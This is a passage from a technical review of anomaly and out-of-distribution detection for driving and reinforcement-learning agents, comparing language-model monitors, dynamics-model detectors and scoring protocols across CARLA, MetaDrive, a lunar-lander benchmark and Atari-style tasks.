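AnoVox labels an object as anomalous regardless of how a driving policy would respond to it. Its recorded car makes contact with any object in its way, and an object that a good policy would easily avoid gets the same label as one that would cause a crash. The labels also don't cover familiar objects that make the car do something dangerous. In one real incident, a Tesla's display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car because a truck ahead was carrying traffic lights that were switched off.

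Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, recreated such cases in CARLA and called them semantic anomalies, meaning unusual combinations of individually familiar things. Their tests included trucks carrying traffic lights, billboards showing stop signs, and, for comparison, strange objects such as an elephant or a boat in the next lane. A rule-based planner drove the car using an ordinary object detector. Every anomaly made the car stop somewhere unsafe, such as in the middle of a junction or on a motorway, so the shift labels and failure labels largely agree.

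Elhafsi and colleagues built a monitor that checked the scene twice a second. One network listed the visible objects in words, such as "a traffic light on a truck", and a language model, text-davinci-003, assessed whether any of these objects might cause the car to make a mistake. Elhafsi and colleagues compared the monitor with a Mahalanobis detector and with SCOD, which estimates the object detector's uncertainty. The table gives the share of anomalies detected and the false positive rate over all normal moments.

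| Monitor | Stop signs on billboards | Traffic lights on trucks | Strange objects | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 94% | 84% | 100% | 22% |
| SCOD | 13% | 63% | 7% | 7% |
| Mahalanobis | 31% | 47% | 67% | 21% |

Most of the language model's false alarms came from the network that described the scene, which sometimes labeled a real stop sign as a picture of one. With correct descriptions from the simulator, the monitor detected every anomaly and its false positive rate fell to 8%.

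The scoring rule was lenient, because a single alarm at any time while an anomaly was in view counted as a detection. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 22% of checks would detect 92% of anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds, which matches the language model's overall result. But the rule alone is unlikely to explain that result, because the Mahalanobis detector raised false alarms on 37% of checks in the episodes with anomalies and still detected only 48% of the anomalies.

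In ordinary scenes, however, the language model flagged only 9% of the object detector's misidentifications, while SCOD flagged 80% at a similar false positive rate. A car could therefore use SCOD to check whether it has identified objects correctly and the language model to check whether their arrangement makes sense.

### Embeddings instead of written reasoning

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 took an average of 18.9 seconds to reason through a scene in writing. A car at 50 km/h travels about 260 metres in that time. Their detector therefore makes its first check with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text or image. It compares the current scene's embedding with stored embeddings of normal driving and raises an alarm if none is similar. A slower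 language model then determines whether the anomaly is dangerous, while the planner keeps several escape routes open.

On the same CARLA scenes, text embeddings from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model detected 95% of anomalies with a false positive rate of 5%, given correct object descriptions. Image embeddings from the vision model CLIP detected 86% at the same false positive rate. But CLIP's stored images included the same routes without the anomalies. When Sinha and colleagues stored only images from other routes, CLIP's false positive rate rose to 57%, because it reacted to harmless differences in scenery. The AD4AD results could depend on the same advantage if the training set included normal frames from the test scenes.

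Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, wanted the detector to locate the anomaly as well. They divided each frame into 256 patches and used DINOv2, a vision model trained on 142 million images, to compute an embedding for each patch. The score of patch j is

sⱼ = −max cos(eⱼ, e′),

where the maximum is over all stored normal patches e′, and the cosine is 1 for embeddings that point the same way. The formula printed in the paper also takes the maximum over the patches of the current frame. Used literally, it would let one familiar patch of road make the whole frame look normal, so anyone reusing the method should score patches separately.

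A second version outlines each object and averages the embeddings inside the outline. Both versions discard very small flagged areas. The table gives the detection rate, then the false positive rate.

| Detector | Traffic lights on trucks | Stop signs on billboards | Strange objects | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30%; 6% | 12%; 3% | 62%; 8% | 33%; 3% |
| DINOv2, patches | 37%; 38% | 4%; 33% | 57%; 33% | 36%; 36% |
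| DINOv2, objects | 54%; 17% | 17%; 11% | 37%; 18% | 44%; 17% |

The patch version mostly detects visual novelty. When a Tesla Cybertruck carried traffic lights, it flagged only the truck, because the stored scenes contained no Cybertrucks. Scoring whole objects helps with the truck scenes, but a stop sign on a billboard remains difficult because both objects are familiar. GPT-4o sometimes identified the billboard and described it as a useful safety reminder.

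These rates are far below the language model's 92% in 2023, although the scenes come from the same collection. Ronecker and colleagues score individual frames, so a monitor that detects an anomaly in one of three frames gets 33%, while the earlier scoring rule could have given it full credit. GPT-4o is also an old model, and its prompt contained only a few examples. Later in 2025, *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* found that prompt-based methods still often missed critical anomalies and raised false alarms, and proposed a more structured sequence of reasoning steps.

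Another approach is to train a detector for known risks. *LSRE* (2025) uses CARLA scenes in which the car must yield to an emergency vehicle behind it, pass a construction zone or stop for a school bus. For each rule, it also trains on only ten clips with a different layout and appearance, then tests on 100 such clips. This checks whether the detector has learned the rule or just the place. However, the approach covers only risks that the developers anticipated.

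### Judging the action as well as the scene

*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) labels a scene together with the car's response, because a strange scene may not be a problem if the car handles it correctly. Driving past a stop sign painted on a billboard is normal, and braking for it is anomalous. If a fire hose lies across the lane, braking is normal and driving over it is anomalous.

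The monitor works in two stages. A vision-language model, Qwen3.8-27B, first uses 2.5 seconds of video from before the outcome to predict whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. It then compares this prediction with the car's actual movement. The test used 235 short clips made by a video generator instead of CARLA, because real examples are rare. The monitor classified 83% of the clips correctly and found 77% of the anomalies. Without the two stages, the same model classified 74.5% correctly and found 54% of the anomalies, but raised fewer false alarms.

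In a variant of the test with almost the same accuracy, the monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard. Failing to react is usually more dangerous. The monitor took a median of 47 seconds per clip in that variant, so it is suitable for reviewing recordings but too slow to intervene.

Adejumo and colleagues also show how much the choice of data split can inflate results. Their fine-tuned model was 94% accurate on new versions of scenarios it had trained on, but only about 74% accurate when whole groups of scenarios were held out of training, which was worse than without fine-tuning. The main results have a related weakness, because the researchers used the same 235 clips to choose the prompt from more than 30 wordings.

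### Abnormal driving in MetaDrive

Bastola, Pesé and colleagues (2025), in *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look only at how the car drives. They rejected AnoVox because it concentrates on anomalous objects, while they wanted sudden turns, tailgating and similar behaviour. AnoVox's one temporal anomaly concerns another vehicle, not the car under test. They chose MetaDrive over CARLA because they needed a very large number of simulated crashes, and CARLA runs much more slowly and has compatibility problems with recent versions of Linux. MetaDrive is a lightweight simulator that generates a new road and new traffic for each drive. The car senses its surroundings with 240 lidar beams and 24 detectors for lane markings and road edges.

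Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds good behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and infers a reward that would explain it. Bastola and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to a competent driving policy, ranked the resulting drives from worst to best, and trained a network to give better drives a higher total reward. If R is the sum of a drive's rewards, the probability that drive B is better than drive A is

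exp(R_B) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

If drive A totals 0 and drive B totals 2, for example, the network gives drive B an 88% chance of being better. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the known ranking.

The detector, TRAP, then trains on 5,000 drives, each labelled by whether the car hit something or left the road. It also trains on shortened copies of the drives that ended badly, which keep the same label. A drive that crashes at step 200 might supply copies that end at steps 40, 90 and 150, all marked as leading to a crash. Because these copies leave out the crash, the detector has to find early signs of trouble. It uses DistilBERT, a small language model, to process the sequence of observations, actions and inferred rewards.

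The test used different labels, which classed more than 14,000 drives as normal or anomalous using rules based on the car's movements. The rules covered zigzagging, sudden braking, sharp turns, frequent lane changes and tailgating. A tailgating car counts as anomalous even if nothing happens. The limit for a sharp turn was a sideways acceleration of 0.8 m/s², chosen because a fifth of people in an earlier study reported discomfort at that level. However, the printed formula leaves out the time between frames. At ten frames a second, the limit would be 8 m/s², which few cars reach in normal driving.

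| Detector | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAP | 0.822 | 0.754 | 0.902 |
| Isolation forest | 0.688 | 0.949 | 0.54 |
| LSTM trained on crashes | 0.656 | 0.925 | 0.508 |
| One-class SVM | 0.611 | 0.503 | 0.777 |
| Alarm on every drive | 0.611 | 0.44 | 1 |

The isolation forest's recall is calculated from its F1 and precision. The last row comes from the noise tests, where some detectors had an F1 of 0.611 and no correlation with the labels, as a detector that always raises an alarm would. For such a detector, an F1 of 0.611 implies that 44% of the test drives were anomalous. The one-class SVM, a standard detector trained without labels, has the same F1 as this detector.

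TRAP clearly does better than that, with an AUROC of 0.90, but its figures imply a false positive rate of about 23%. If only one drive in 100 were anomalous, fewer than 4% of its alarms would be correct. Bastola and colleagues accept some loss of precision because they consider missed anomalies more serious.

The results under sensor noise are hard to interpret and are weak evidence of robustness, because the noise improved detection. When randomly chosen lidar readings dropped to zero, TRAP's F1 rose from 0.822 to as much as 0.877, and the isolation forest's rose from 0.688 to 0.873, almost matching TRAP's. Bastola and colleagues suggest that noise can increase the contrast between normal and anomalous drives.

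TRAP's training is meant to produce early warnings, but the evaluation classifies whole drives after removing their final steps. Unlike the Udacity studies, it doesn't measure how long before a crash the detector could have raised an alarm.

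## How the scoring protocol changes the ranking of detectors

Changing only the scoring rule can move a detector from near the top of a ranking to near the bottom. The clearest evidence comes from small control tasks, where researchers can repeat an episode with and without a fault. The main test uses a simulated moon lander, so its scores don't carry over to Atari games or driving simulators, but the scoring problems it exposes can arise wherever an agent acts over time.

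Mittag and colleagues released this test, OOD-RL-Bench, in July 2026. The same trained agent flies every episode. It receives eight numbers: the lander's position, velocity, tilt and rate of turn, and whether each leg is touching the ground. At each step it fires one of three engines or none. The benchmark fits eight detectors on 30 normal episodes of up to 500 steps. It then runs 20 further episodes for each of nine faults, with the fault starting at step 166.

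### Why some faults have to happen live

Five of the faults alter a finished recording. They add noise, set random readings to zero, shuffle some readings over time, shift all the readings to a new range (a "regime switch"), or replace each reading with one from up to ten steps earlier. The other four act on the lander in flight. One makes an engine command stick. Another multiplies every change in the lander's state by a constant, a third does so only when the main engine fires, and the last increases the multiplier gradually over 200 steps.

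If the main engine sticks on at step 166, the lander slows or climbs, the agent reacts, and each reaction changes what happens next. Writing "main engine" into the action column of a finished recording would reproduce none of this. The lander would keep descending as before even though the action column showed its main engine firing, and a detector that predicts the next state from the action could flag a contradiction that no real fault would produce. In the live version, the detectors receive the commands the agent gave, not the ones the engines carried out, much as they would from an ordinary flight log.

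A sensor fault changes the readings but not the lander, so researchers can add it to a recorded episode and give every detector the same altered data. But the agent flew that episode on correct readings, so the recording leaves out the fault's effect on its actions. An agent flying with a delayed sensor would act on old information and might crash. Danesh and Fern corrupted the readings before the policy received them, so their sensor tests include such consequences.

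### A rising score can look like detection

Many benchmarks label the steps before a fault as normal and the steps after it as OOD, then compute the AUROC within the episode. Suppose a detector scores each step of a six-step episode by its step number. If steps 3 to 6 are labelled OOD but the experimenter never switches the fault on, the AUROC is still 1.0, because every step labelled OOD scores higher than both steps labelled normal.

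A much weaker trend can also inflate the AUROC. If the score rises over the episode by twice the standard deviation of its random noise, and the labels change a third of the way through, the trend alone gives an AUROC of about 0.75. Such trends are common because prediction errors often grow late in an episode, for example when the lander's legs touch the ground.

A null baseline measures this effect. Mittag and colleagues score normal episodes as if a fault had started at step 166, and use the resulting AUROC to adjust the original one:

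adjusted AUROC = raw AUROC − null AUROC + 0.5,

with the result limited to the range from 0 to 1. In the counting example, this gives 1.0 − 1.0 + 0.5 = 0.5, which is chance.

The main method, matched-time negatives, avoids the subtraction. It pairs each faulty episode with a clean episode that has the same random seed, and compares the scores after the fault only with the clean episode's scores from the same steps. In the counting example, both sets of scores are 3, 4, 5 and 6, so the AUROC is again 0.5 when ties count as half.

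The correction affects the Lyapunov detector most. This detector measures how quickly a trajectory moves away from its nearest neighbour in the normal data. Its average raw AUROC was 0.901, close to the 0.935 of the best detector, PEDM. With matched times, its AUROC fell to 0.539, while PEDM's fell only to 0.874. The Lyapunov detector also scored 0.812 on normal episodes with false labels, because most of its apparent success came from distinguishing late steps from early ones.

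The two corrections don't always agree. The formula gives PEDM about 0.76, well below its matched score. It underrates a detector that both drifts and detects, because a raw AUROC can't exceed 1. For example, a perfect detector with a null AUROC of 0.68 would get only 0.82 after adjustment. Mittag and colleagues therefore rank detectors by the matched score and use the adjusted score as a diagnostic.

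Matching can also understate a detector's ability, because it pools all the steps after the fault before comparing them. Suppose a real fault adds 0.5 to the counting detector's score, giving 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5 against the twin's 3, 4, 5 and 6. Every faulty score is higher than the clean score at the same step, but the faulty score is higher in only 10 of the 16 pairs across all steps, so the AUROC is 0.625. Subtracting the normal score for each step first would raise it to 1.0. In a follow-up study in November 2026, Mittag and colleagues built a similar correction into their detector, which compares each score with its normal average and spread at that step. Compared with using one average for the whole episode, this raised the AUROC by only 0.009 but triggered the alarm 16 steps earlier.

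A twin also controls only for time. After a live fault, the clean lander may be resting on the ground while the faulty one is still hovering. A detector that gives hovering a higher score would separate the two runs without detecting the fault. This would be a bigger problem for cars, since a car that brakes early may be on a different street from its twin a minute later. Matching cars by location would make more sense, and Fail2Drive's paired routes would allow it.

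### The lander results

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) introduces PEDM, a probabilistic ensemble dynamics model. Five networks each predict a probability distribution over the next state from the current state and action. PEDM draws 200 samples from each distribution and uses the smallest prediction error among all 1,000 as its anomaly score, so one good prediction is enough to make a step look normal. Using the variance of the samples instead worked much worse. On a Cartpole task with severe faults, it had an AUROC of 0.49, compared with 0.96 for the prediction error. Haider and colleagues suggest that the networks often make similar, overconfident mistakes in unfamiliar states, which keeps the variance low.

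The table shows each lander detector's results, averaged over the nine faults. The last column is the null baseline. The longest possible delay is 334 steps.

| Detector | Matched AUROC | False positive rate at 95% detection | Delay, steps | AUROC with no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 0.378 | 272 | 0.68 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 0.384 | 49 | 0.64 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 0.609 | 163 | 0.38 |
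| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 0.642 | 132 | 0.67 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 0.668 | 130 | 0.46 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 0.743 | 109 | 0.66 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 0.742 | 262 | 0.81 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 0.806 | 146 | 0.64 |

The time-series detector summarises a rolling window of recent states with statistics such as their average and range. The kernel density detector estimates how common a state is in the normal data. The Mahalanobis detector works on the lander's trajectory data, unlike the Atari version, which uses the policy network's features.

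These averages hide large differences between faults. The next table shows the detector with the highest matched AUROC for each one.

| Fault | Best detector | Matched AUROC | False positive rate at 95% detection | Delay, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Readings set to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Shuffled readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0 | 0 |
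| Regime switch | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.006 | 0 |
| Delayed readings | PEDM | 0.697 | 0.846 | 323 |
| Stuck engine | Kernel density | 0.919 | 0.509 | 45 |
| Scaled dynamics | PEDM | 0.927 | 0.170 | 297 |
| Scaled only with main engine | PEDM | 0.636 | 0.876 | 334 |
| Gradual scaling | PEDM | 0.869 | 0.487 | 326 |

Delayed readings are hard to detect because each one is a normal reading from a few steps earlier. The main-engine fault has the same labelling problem as one-armed Boxing on Atari, since every step after the onset is labelled OOD even when the engine is off. If the main engine fired on 27% of those steps, a detector that recognised every firing step and guessed on the rest would have an AUROC of about 0.64, the same as PEDM's.

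A detector can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms. On the stuck-engine fault, kernel density scores 0.919, but catching 95% of the faulty steps would also mean flagging half of the clean ones. It scores well because the fault takes the lander into unusual states, not because it diagnoses the engine.

A detector's score also depends on the strength of the fault. PEDM's AUROC for scaled dynamics was 0.927 when every change in the lander's state was 2.2 times its normal size, and 0.608 when every change was 1.15 times normal.

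### The best ranking can have the slowest alarm

PEDM had the highest AUROC in the lander test but the longest average delay. Under the main-engine fault, its delay equalled the maximum, so in effect it never raised a useful alarm in any of the 20 episodes. This happened because Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score in held-out normal data, and many faulty steps scored higher than the matching clean ones without reaching that threshold.

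A threshold set at the maximum normal score also becomes stricter as the amount of normal data grows. If n normal scores are exchangeable with a new one, the new one exceeds them all with probability 1/(n + 1). Haider and colleagues saw this effect when they compared threshold rules using five normal episodes per task. On Cartpole, with 200 steps per episode, the maximum gave an F1 of 0.92 and the average normal score gave 0.62. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 1,000 steps per episode, the maximum gave 0.60 and the average gave 0.83.

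In the November study, Mittag and colleagues instead set most thresholds at the 95th percentile of normal scores, and PEDM's average delay fell from 272 steps to 12.5. The tasks and faults also changed, so the threshold isn't the only possible reason for the drop. The shorter delay also isn't strong evidence of fast detection, because with a false positive rate of 5%, independent false alarms alone would produce an average delay of 19 steps.

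A detector's threshold has to work in every episode, but averaging the AUROC over episodes can hide the fact that no single threshold does. Suppose the score rises from 1 to 2 after a fault in one episode and from 3 to 4 in another. Each episode has an AUROC of 1.0, but pooling them gives 0.75, because the normal score of 3 in the second episode is higher than the faulty score of 2 in the first. The same could happen to a driving detector if one track were always harder to reconstruct than another. Danesh and Fern compute the AUROC within each run and then average, as do Mittag and colleagues.

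### The choice of faults and agents

The November study covered six tasks, including the lander, walking robots and a simplified Breakout. Before running any detector, Mittag and colleagues chose the strength of each fault based on its effect on the data, so that they couldn't favour a particular method. Of 54 combinations of task and fault, 15 failed their checks, for example because a stronger setting had less effect. Only four faults passed in all six tasks: noise, readings set to zero, the regime switch and the stuck actuator.

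This selection probably helped to change the ranking, because the four shared faults leave out the three kinds of altered dynamics on which PEDM had been best. On the lander, PEDM beat the time-series detector by 0.874 to 0.839 in July but lost by 0.885 to 0.913 in November. But the November figures also average over ten trained agents and five fault strengths, so the selection may not explain the whole reversal.

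The number of agents matters because a detector may work well only on one agent's behaviour. In a pilot with a single agent and ordinary before-and-after labels, giving a detector access to the agent's actions appeared to raise its AUROC by 0.09. With matched times and ten agents per task, the gain was 0.010. Mittag and colleagues changed both conditions at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the original gain came from score drift. They did find drift in 8 of their 15 detectors, including PEDM and their own proposal. These eight separated falsely labelled steps on entirely normal runs.

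### Earlier benchmarks

In December 2021, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro wrote that reinforcement learning lacked benchmarks for OOD detection, and they introduced one of the first. Danesh and Fern had posted another five months earlier. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's benchmark is now mainly of historical interest. Haider and colleagues objected that it covered only simple tasks and, as of 2023, was not publicly available.

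Haider and colleagues started each fault at a random step, but this doesn't remove the effect of time. When they changed the physics or actions by about 1%, which barely affected the agent's reward, several detectors scored far below chance. A nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 0.27 on Cartpole. At the start of an episode, the system moves quickly into a stable position and stays there. These opening steps are therefore rare in the fitting data and get high anomaly scores, even though they are labelled normal.

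This also affects the comparison under severe faults, where PEDM scored 0.96 on Cartpole and the nearest-neighbour detector 0.49. With the 1% faults as a rough null baseline, the adjustment formula gives 0.91 and 0.72, which reduces PEDM's lead from 0.47 to 0.19. Unusual openings might also explain some of the below-chance scores that Zollicoffer and colleagues reported on Atari, if the ordinary states in their comparison came from early in each game.

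Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, designed a fault that detectors based on one-step prediction were likely to miss. The agent's readings are noisy throughout the episode, but after the onset the noise becomes correlated over time:

Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where Y is the noise, ε is its new random part at each step, and φ was 0.95 in their illustration. They kept the overall size of the noise constant, which requires ε to shrink to about 31% of its previous size. Each reading is then as plausible as before, but an error now persists for many steps, as it would with a smudge on a camera lens. When the observation consisted only of this noise, PEDM's AUROC was 0.51.

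The detector DEXTER computes hundreds of statistics for each reading over the last ten steps, including its correlation with its own earlier values. An isolation forest then splits the data at random values and counts how many splits it takes to isolate a new point, since unusual points need fewer. DEXTER reached an AUROC of 0.89 in the test where PEDM did no better than chance. DEXTER+C, a version that adds up scores over time, raised an alarm after about 20 steps, while the equivalent version of PEDM did not raise one within the 200 steps.

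On ordinary faults, which detector does better depends on the metric. When a severe fault changed the size of a robot arm's actions, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.95 and DEXTER had 0.69. But with accumulated scores, DEXTER took 53 steps to raise an alarm, and PEDM took 197. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors.

Some of DEXTER's other results need a null baseline. Its AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.76 for all ten minor faults on two tasks, and on Cartpole it averaged 0.75 for minor faults but only 0.62 for severe ones. A weaker fault shouldn't be easier to detect, and a score that rises during every episode could produce results this uniform. However, DEXTER was one of the seven detectors that didn't separate the false labels in the November study, though that study used neither of these two tasks. Scoring normal episodes of both tasks with the same labels would show whether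 a rising score explains the results.

DEXTER is also slow. In November, it took 4 to 117 milliseconds per step, depending on the task, while PEDM took a median of 0.2 milliseconds. Aljaafari and colleagues had already addressed this in 2025 by replacing DEXTER's hundreds of statistics with two.

### What to report with a score

A detector's score on an Atari game or in a driving simulator is hard to interpret without five pieces of information:

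- *Fitting data*: how many normal runs the detector learned from, how many trained agents produced them, and whether they include the test scenes. In CARLA, CLIP raised far more false alarms once its stored images left out the test routes.
- *Onset*: when the change begins, how strong it is, and whether the clock starts when the experimenter makes the change or when it first becomes observable.
- *Threshold rule*: the percentile or maximum used, the number of normal scores behind it, and whether the test episodes influenced the choice, as they apparently did in the CARLA braking test.
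- *Negatives*: whether the normal states come from earlier in the same run, from the same steps of a clean twin or from separate recordings. If they come from earlier in the run, the result needs a null baseline. An AUROC also needs a note on whether it pools episodes or averages over them.
- *False alarms*: the rate at the threshold that produced the reported delay, and whether it is per step, per episode or per hour. Nasvytis and colleagues aimed for false alarms in 1% of normal episodes. A rate of 1% per step would produce at least one false alarm in 87% of 200-step episodes if the alarms were independent.

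## How well detectors carry over between Atari and driving

A good Atari result could help developers of driving detectors in three ways. The same method may work once they refit it to a driving agent, the fitted detector may work without refitting, or the best detector on Atari may also be the best one for driving. There is some evidence that methods carry over, but almost none that fitted detectors do, and rankings often change even between similar tasks.

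### Refitting a recipe for driving

Zhang and colleagues tested the 2024 version of MDX on autonomous driving scenarios, Atari games and classic control tasks, and concluded that it was effective in all three. This supports reusing the method across domains, but not reusing a fitted detector, because MDX scores the internal features of one policy network and every new agent needs its own means and covariances.

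Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Detecting Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, tested a similar method in a highway simulator. Their agent, trained with PPO, received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles instead of images. It could move left, move right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. An attacker altered the readings to make the agent brake constantly, accelerate constantly or keep changing lanes. The detectors used the activations of both hidden layers, 512 numbers in all, and learned from 500 normal states.

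Against the strongest attacks, nine of the eleven detectors had an AUROC of at least 0.99. The minimum covariance determinant, which the robust version of MDX uses, reached 0.94. Pintor and colleagues suggest that skewed data lowered the performance of the statistical methods. The small sample probably contributed too, because 500 states are too few to determine a covariance matrix for 512 features. MDX reduces its features to 50 before estimating the covariance.

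Pintor and colleagues also ran a detector live and stopped the episode at the first alarm, as if the car had pulled into an emergency lane. They report that this prevented the crashes. However, they set the false positive rate at 10% per step, and an episode can last 40 steps. If false alarms were independent, they would stop 98.5% of full-length episodes even without an attack. A comparison with stopping at random moments would show how many crashes the detector itself prevented.

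Reconstruction error, the signal that SelfOracle uses in the Udacity simulator, also works on a physical car. Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, trained an autoencoder and a world model on normal laps by a DonkeyCar, a small self-driving car, on an indoor track about 20 metres long. They then tested four faults: darkness, blur, noise in the steering and throttle commands, and delayed or frozen images. The table gives the AUROC. The dynamics score combines the world model's uncertainty with steering patterns, such as how long the car holds one angle.

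| Signal | Darkness | Blur | Noisy commands | Delayed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.899 | 0.798 | 0.813 | 0.809 |
| Dynamics score | 0.608 | 0.516 | 0.669 | 0.558 |
| Both combined | 0.897 | 0.785 | 0.843 | 0.810 |
| Dropout uncertainty | 0.461 | 0.453 | 0.490 | 0.535 |

Reconstruction error detected the command and delay faults almost as well as the visual ones, although each image looked normal when the fault began. Mao and colleagues explain that these faults take the car off its usual path, so the camera then shows unfamiliar views. Similar detectors may have done poorly on frozen images in the CARLA recordings used to test CODiT because a freeze in a recording can't affect where the car goes.

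The explanation may be incomplete. Mao and colleagues label a frame unsafe if the car is too far from the centre of the track, and 47.5% of the frames in their normal data were unsafe. The share rose only to 52.4% with noisy commands and 57.4% with delayed images. If the normal test laps had the same share as the normal data, a detector that perfectly recognised unsafe positions, but nothing else, would have an AUROC of only about 0.55 on delayed images. The car may have strayed further from the centre during the faults, or the recordings may have differed in another way, such as in lighting. Scoring normal laps from a separate session would help distinguish these explanations.

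### The world-model detectors outside Atari

Zollicoffer and colleagues also ran their three detectors on two other kinds of environment, DeepMind Control and MiniGrid. In DeepMind Control, the detectors received images of simulated bodies, such as a walker and a four-legged robot, that move by continuous joint forces. MiniGrid is a grid world in which the agent collects a key, opens a door and reaches a goal. The researchers developed the KL bound and PP-Mare before choosing Atari and DeepMind Control as tests, so they didn't design either method around those environments.

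The table averages the published AUROCs and counts every score of "at least 0.99" as 0.99.

| Test | Changes | KL bound | PP-Mare | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 12 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| MiniGrid | 5 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| DeepMind Control, perturbations | 8 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| DeepMind Control, low noise | 4 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| DeepMind Control, high noise | 4 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
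| DeepMind Control, friction | 4 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| DeepMind Control, damping | 4 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

The KL bound had or shared the highest AUROC on all 12 Atari changes but only 16 of the 24 DeepMind Control changes. Its scores there ranged from 0.507, when the four-legged robot's joints had high damping, to above 0.99. RIQN was best on seven changes, including low noise in all four tasks.

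RIQN raised many false alarms, with a false positive rate of 68% on the pole-balancing task. The KL bound's rate was at most 1% in every environment. RIQN reacted to every change in the pole-balancing task within about six steps, while the KL bound took 20 to 52 steps for all but one of them. But RIQN's speed on this task is not evidence of detection, because independent false alarms at a rate of 68% would produce an average delay of about half a step.

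The MiniGrid experiments also show that a detector's accuracy depends on where the agent went during training. In one test, Zollicoffer and colleagues disabled the goal and counted only the agent's interactions with this fake goal as novel. The KL bound's accuracy was 0.49. The agent had always moved from the left of the map to the right, so its world model had never learned what the door looked like from the other side. The detector raised false alarms at that view, which had already been possible during training. When the researchers trained the agent from both sides of the map, accuracy rose to 0.91.

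The low score depends partly on how OOD is defined. The back of the door was unlike anything in training, so an alarm there is correct if OOD means unlikely under the training distribution, and wrong only if it means that the environment has changed. A detector trained on drives in one direction along a route would have the same problem on the way back. Stocco and Calzana avoided this in the Udacity simulator by recording training laps in both directions.

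None of these environments involves driving, and the later CARLA study that used the same surprise signal has no comparable detection scores.

### Moving a fitted detector

No published study appears to have fitted a detector on Atari and run it unchanged in a driving simulator. The result would mean little, because a detector fitted to a Freeway agent should flag every CARLA image. A general-purpose image network, a threshold or a rule for setting one could reasonably carry over.

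Fixed thresholds carry over poorly between environments, even within the tests by Zollicoffer and colleagues. The best threshold for PP-Mare was 0.5 on Freeway and 7 for the walker. For RIQN, it was 0.0000001 on Freeway and 0.1 on every DeepMind Control task, a million times higher. The KL bound needs no threshold, so its rule can stay the same across environments, but it still requires training a world model for each one.

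Moving a detector from a driving simulator to a real car makes more sense, because developers want the same agent to drive in both. Clean tests of this are hard to find. *SENSE-VAD* (Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz, 2026) includes real footage for this purpose. The benchmark covers 15 kinds of socially unusual event, such as a child running away from a parent. Most clips come from CARLA, but four anomalous clips and two normal ones show real streets. The main results combine real and simulated frames in one AUROC, so they don't measure how well a method transfers. Only six of the 60 test clips are real, so a detector could fail on all of them with little effect on its score.

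The best of eleven methods had an AUROC of only 0.57, and two that measure distance from normal features scored 0.37 and 0.38. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a running child moves in an ordinary way, so the features look normal. But that alone would give a score near 0.5. A score of 0.37 means the anomalous frames tended to look more ordinary than the normal ones, which may reflect differences between the clips.

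One part of the DonkeyCar system did carry over from artificial faults to physical ones. Mao and colleagues trained a network to predict whether the car would stay safe, and this network was overconfident when conditions changed. They corrected its confidence p with

p′ = sigmoid(logit(p) / T),

where T increases with the anomaly scores. If T is 2, for example, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%. They learned how strongly T should respond from faults created in software, such as fog and pixelated images, and then tested it on the four physical faults. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.116, compared with 0.184 for the best alternative. But the autoencoder, the world model and the normal data all came from the same physical car. The experiment therefore shows transfer between kinds of fault, not from a simulator to a car.

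Failure labels may not transfer between simulators either, since DAVE-2 failed on some stretches of road in only one of them. A detector that correctly predicts those failures would raise false alarms if it flagged the same stretches in another simulator.

### Does the ranking stay the same?

No published study appears to have ranked the same set of detectors on both Atari and driving. The closest evidence comes from other pairs of environments, and it suggests that rankings carry over poorly. PP-Mare had a higher AUROC than RIQN on eight of the twelve Atari changes and a lower one on two. On the DeepMind Control robot tests, RIQN had the higher AUROC on 18 of 24. Choosing between the two from the Atari results alone would therefore have meant using the detector with the lower AUROC on most of the robot tests.

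Detector rankings also change from one simple control task to another. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* compares five detectors on four such tasks. The paper's own detector, which predicts transitions with an ensemble of autoencoders, ranked first on all four, but the order of the others varied. PEDM, the ensemble dynamics model, ranked second on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and last on Cartpole.

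Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. For n detectors, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

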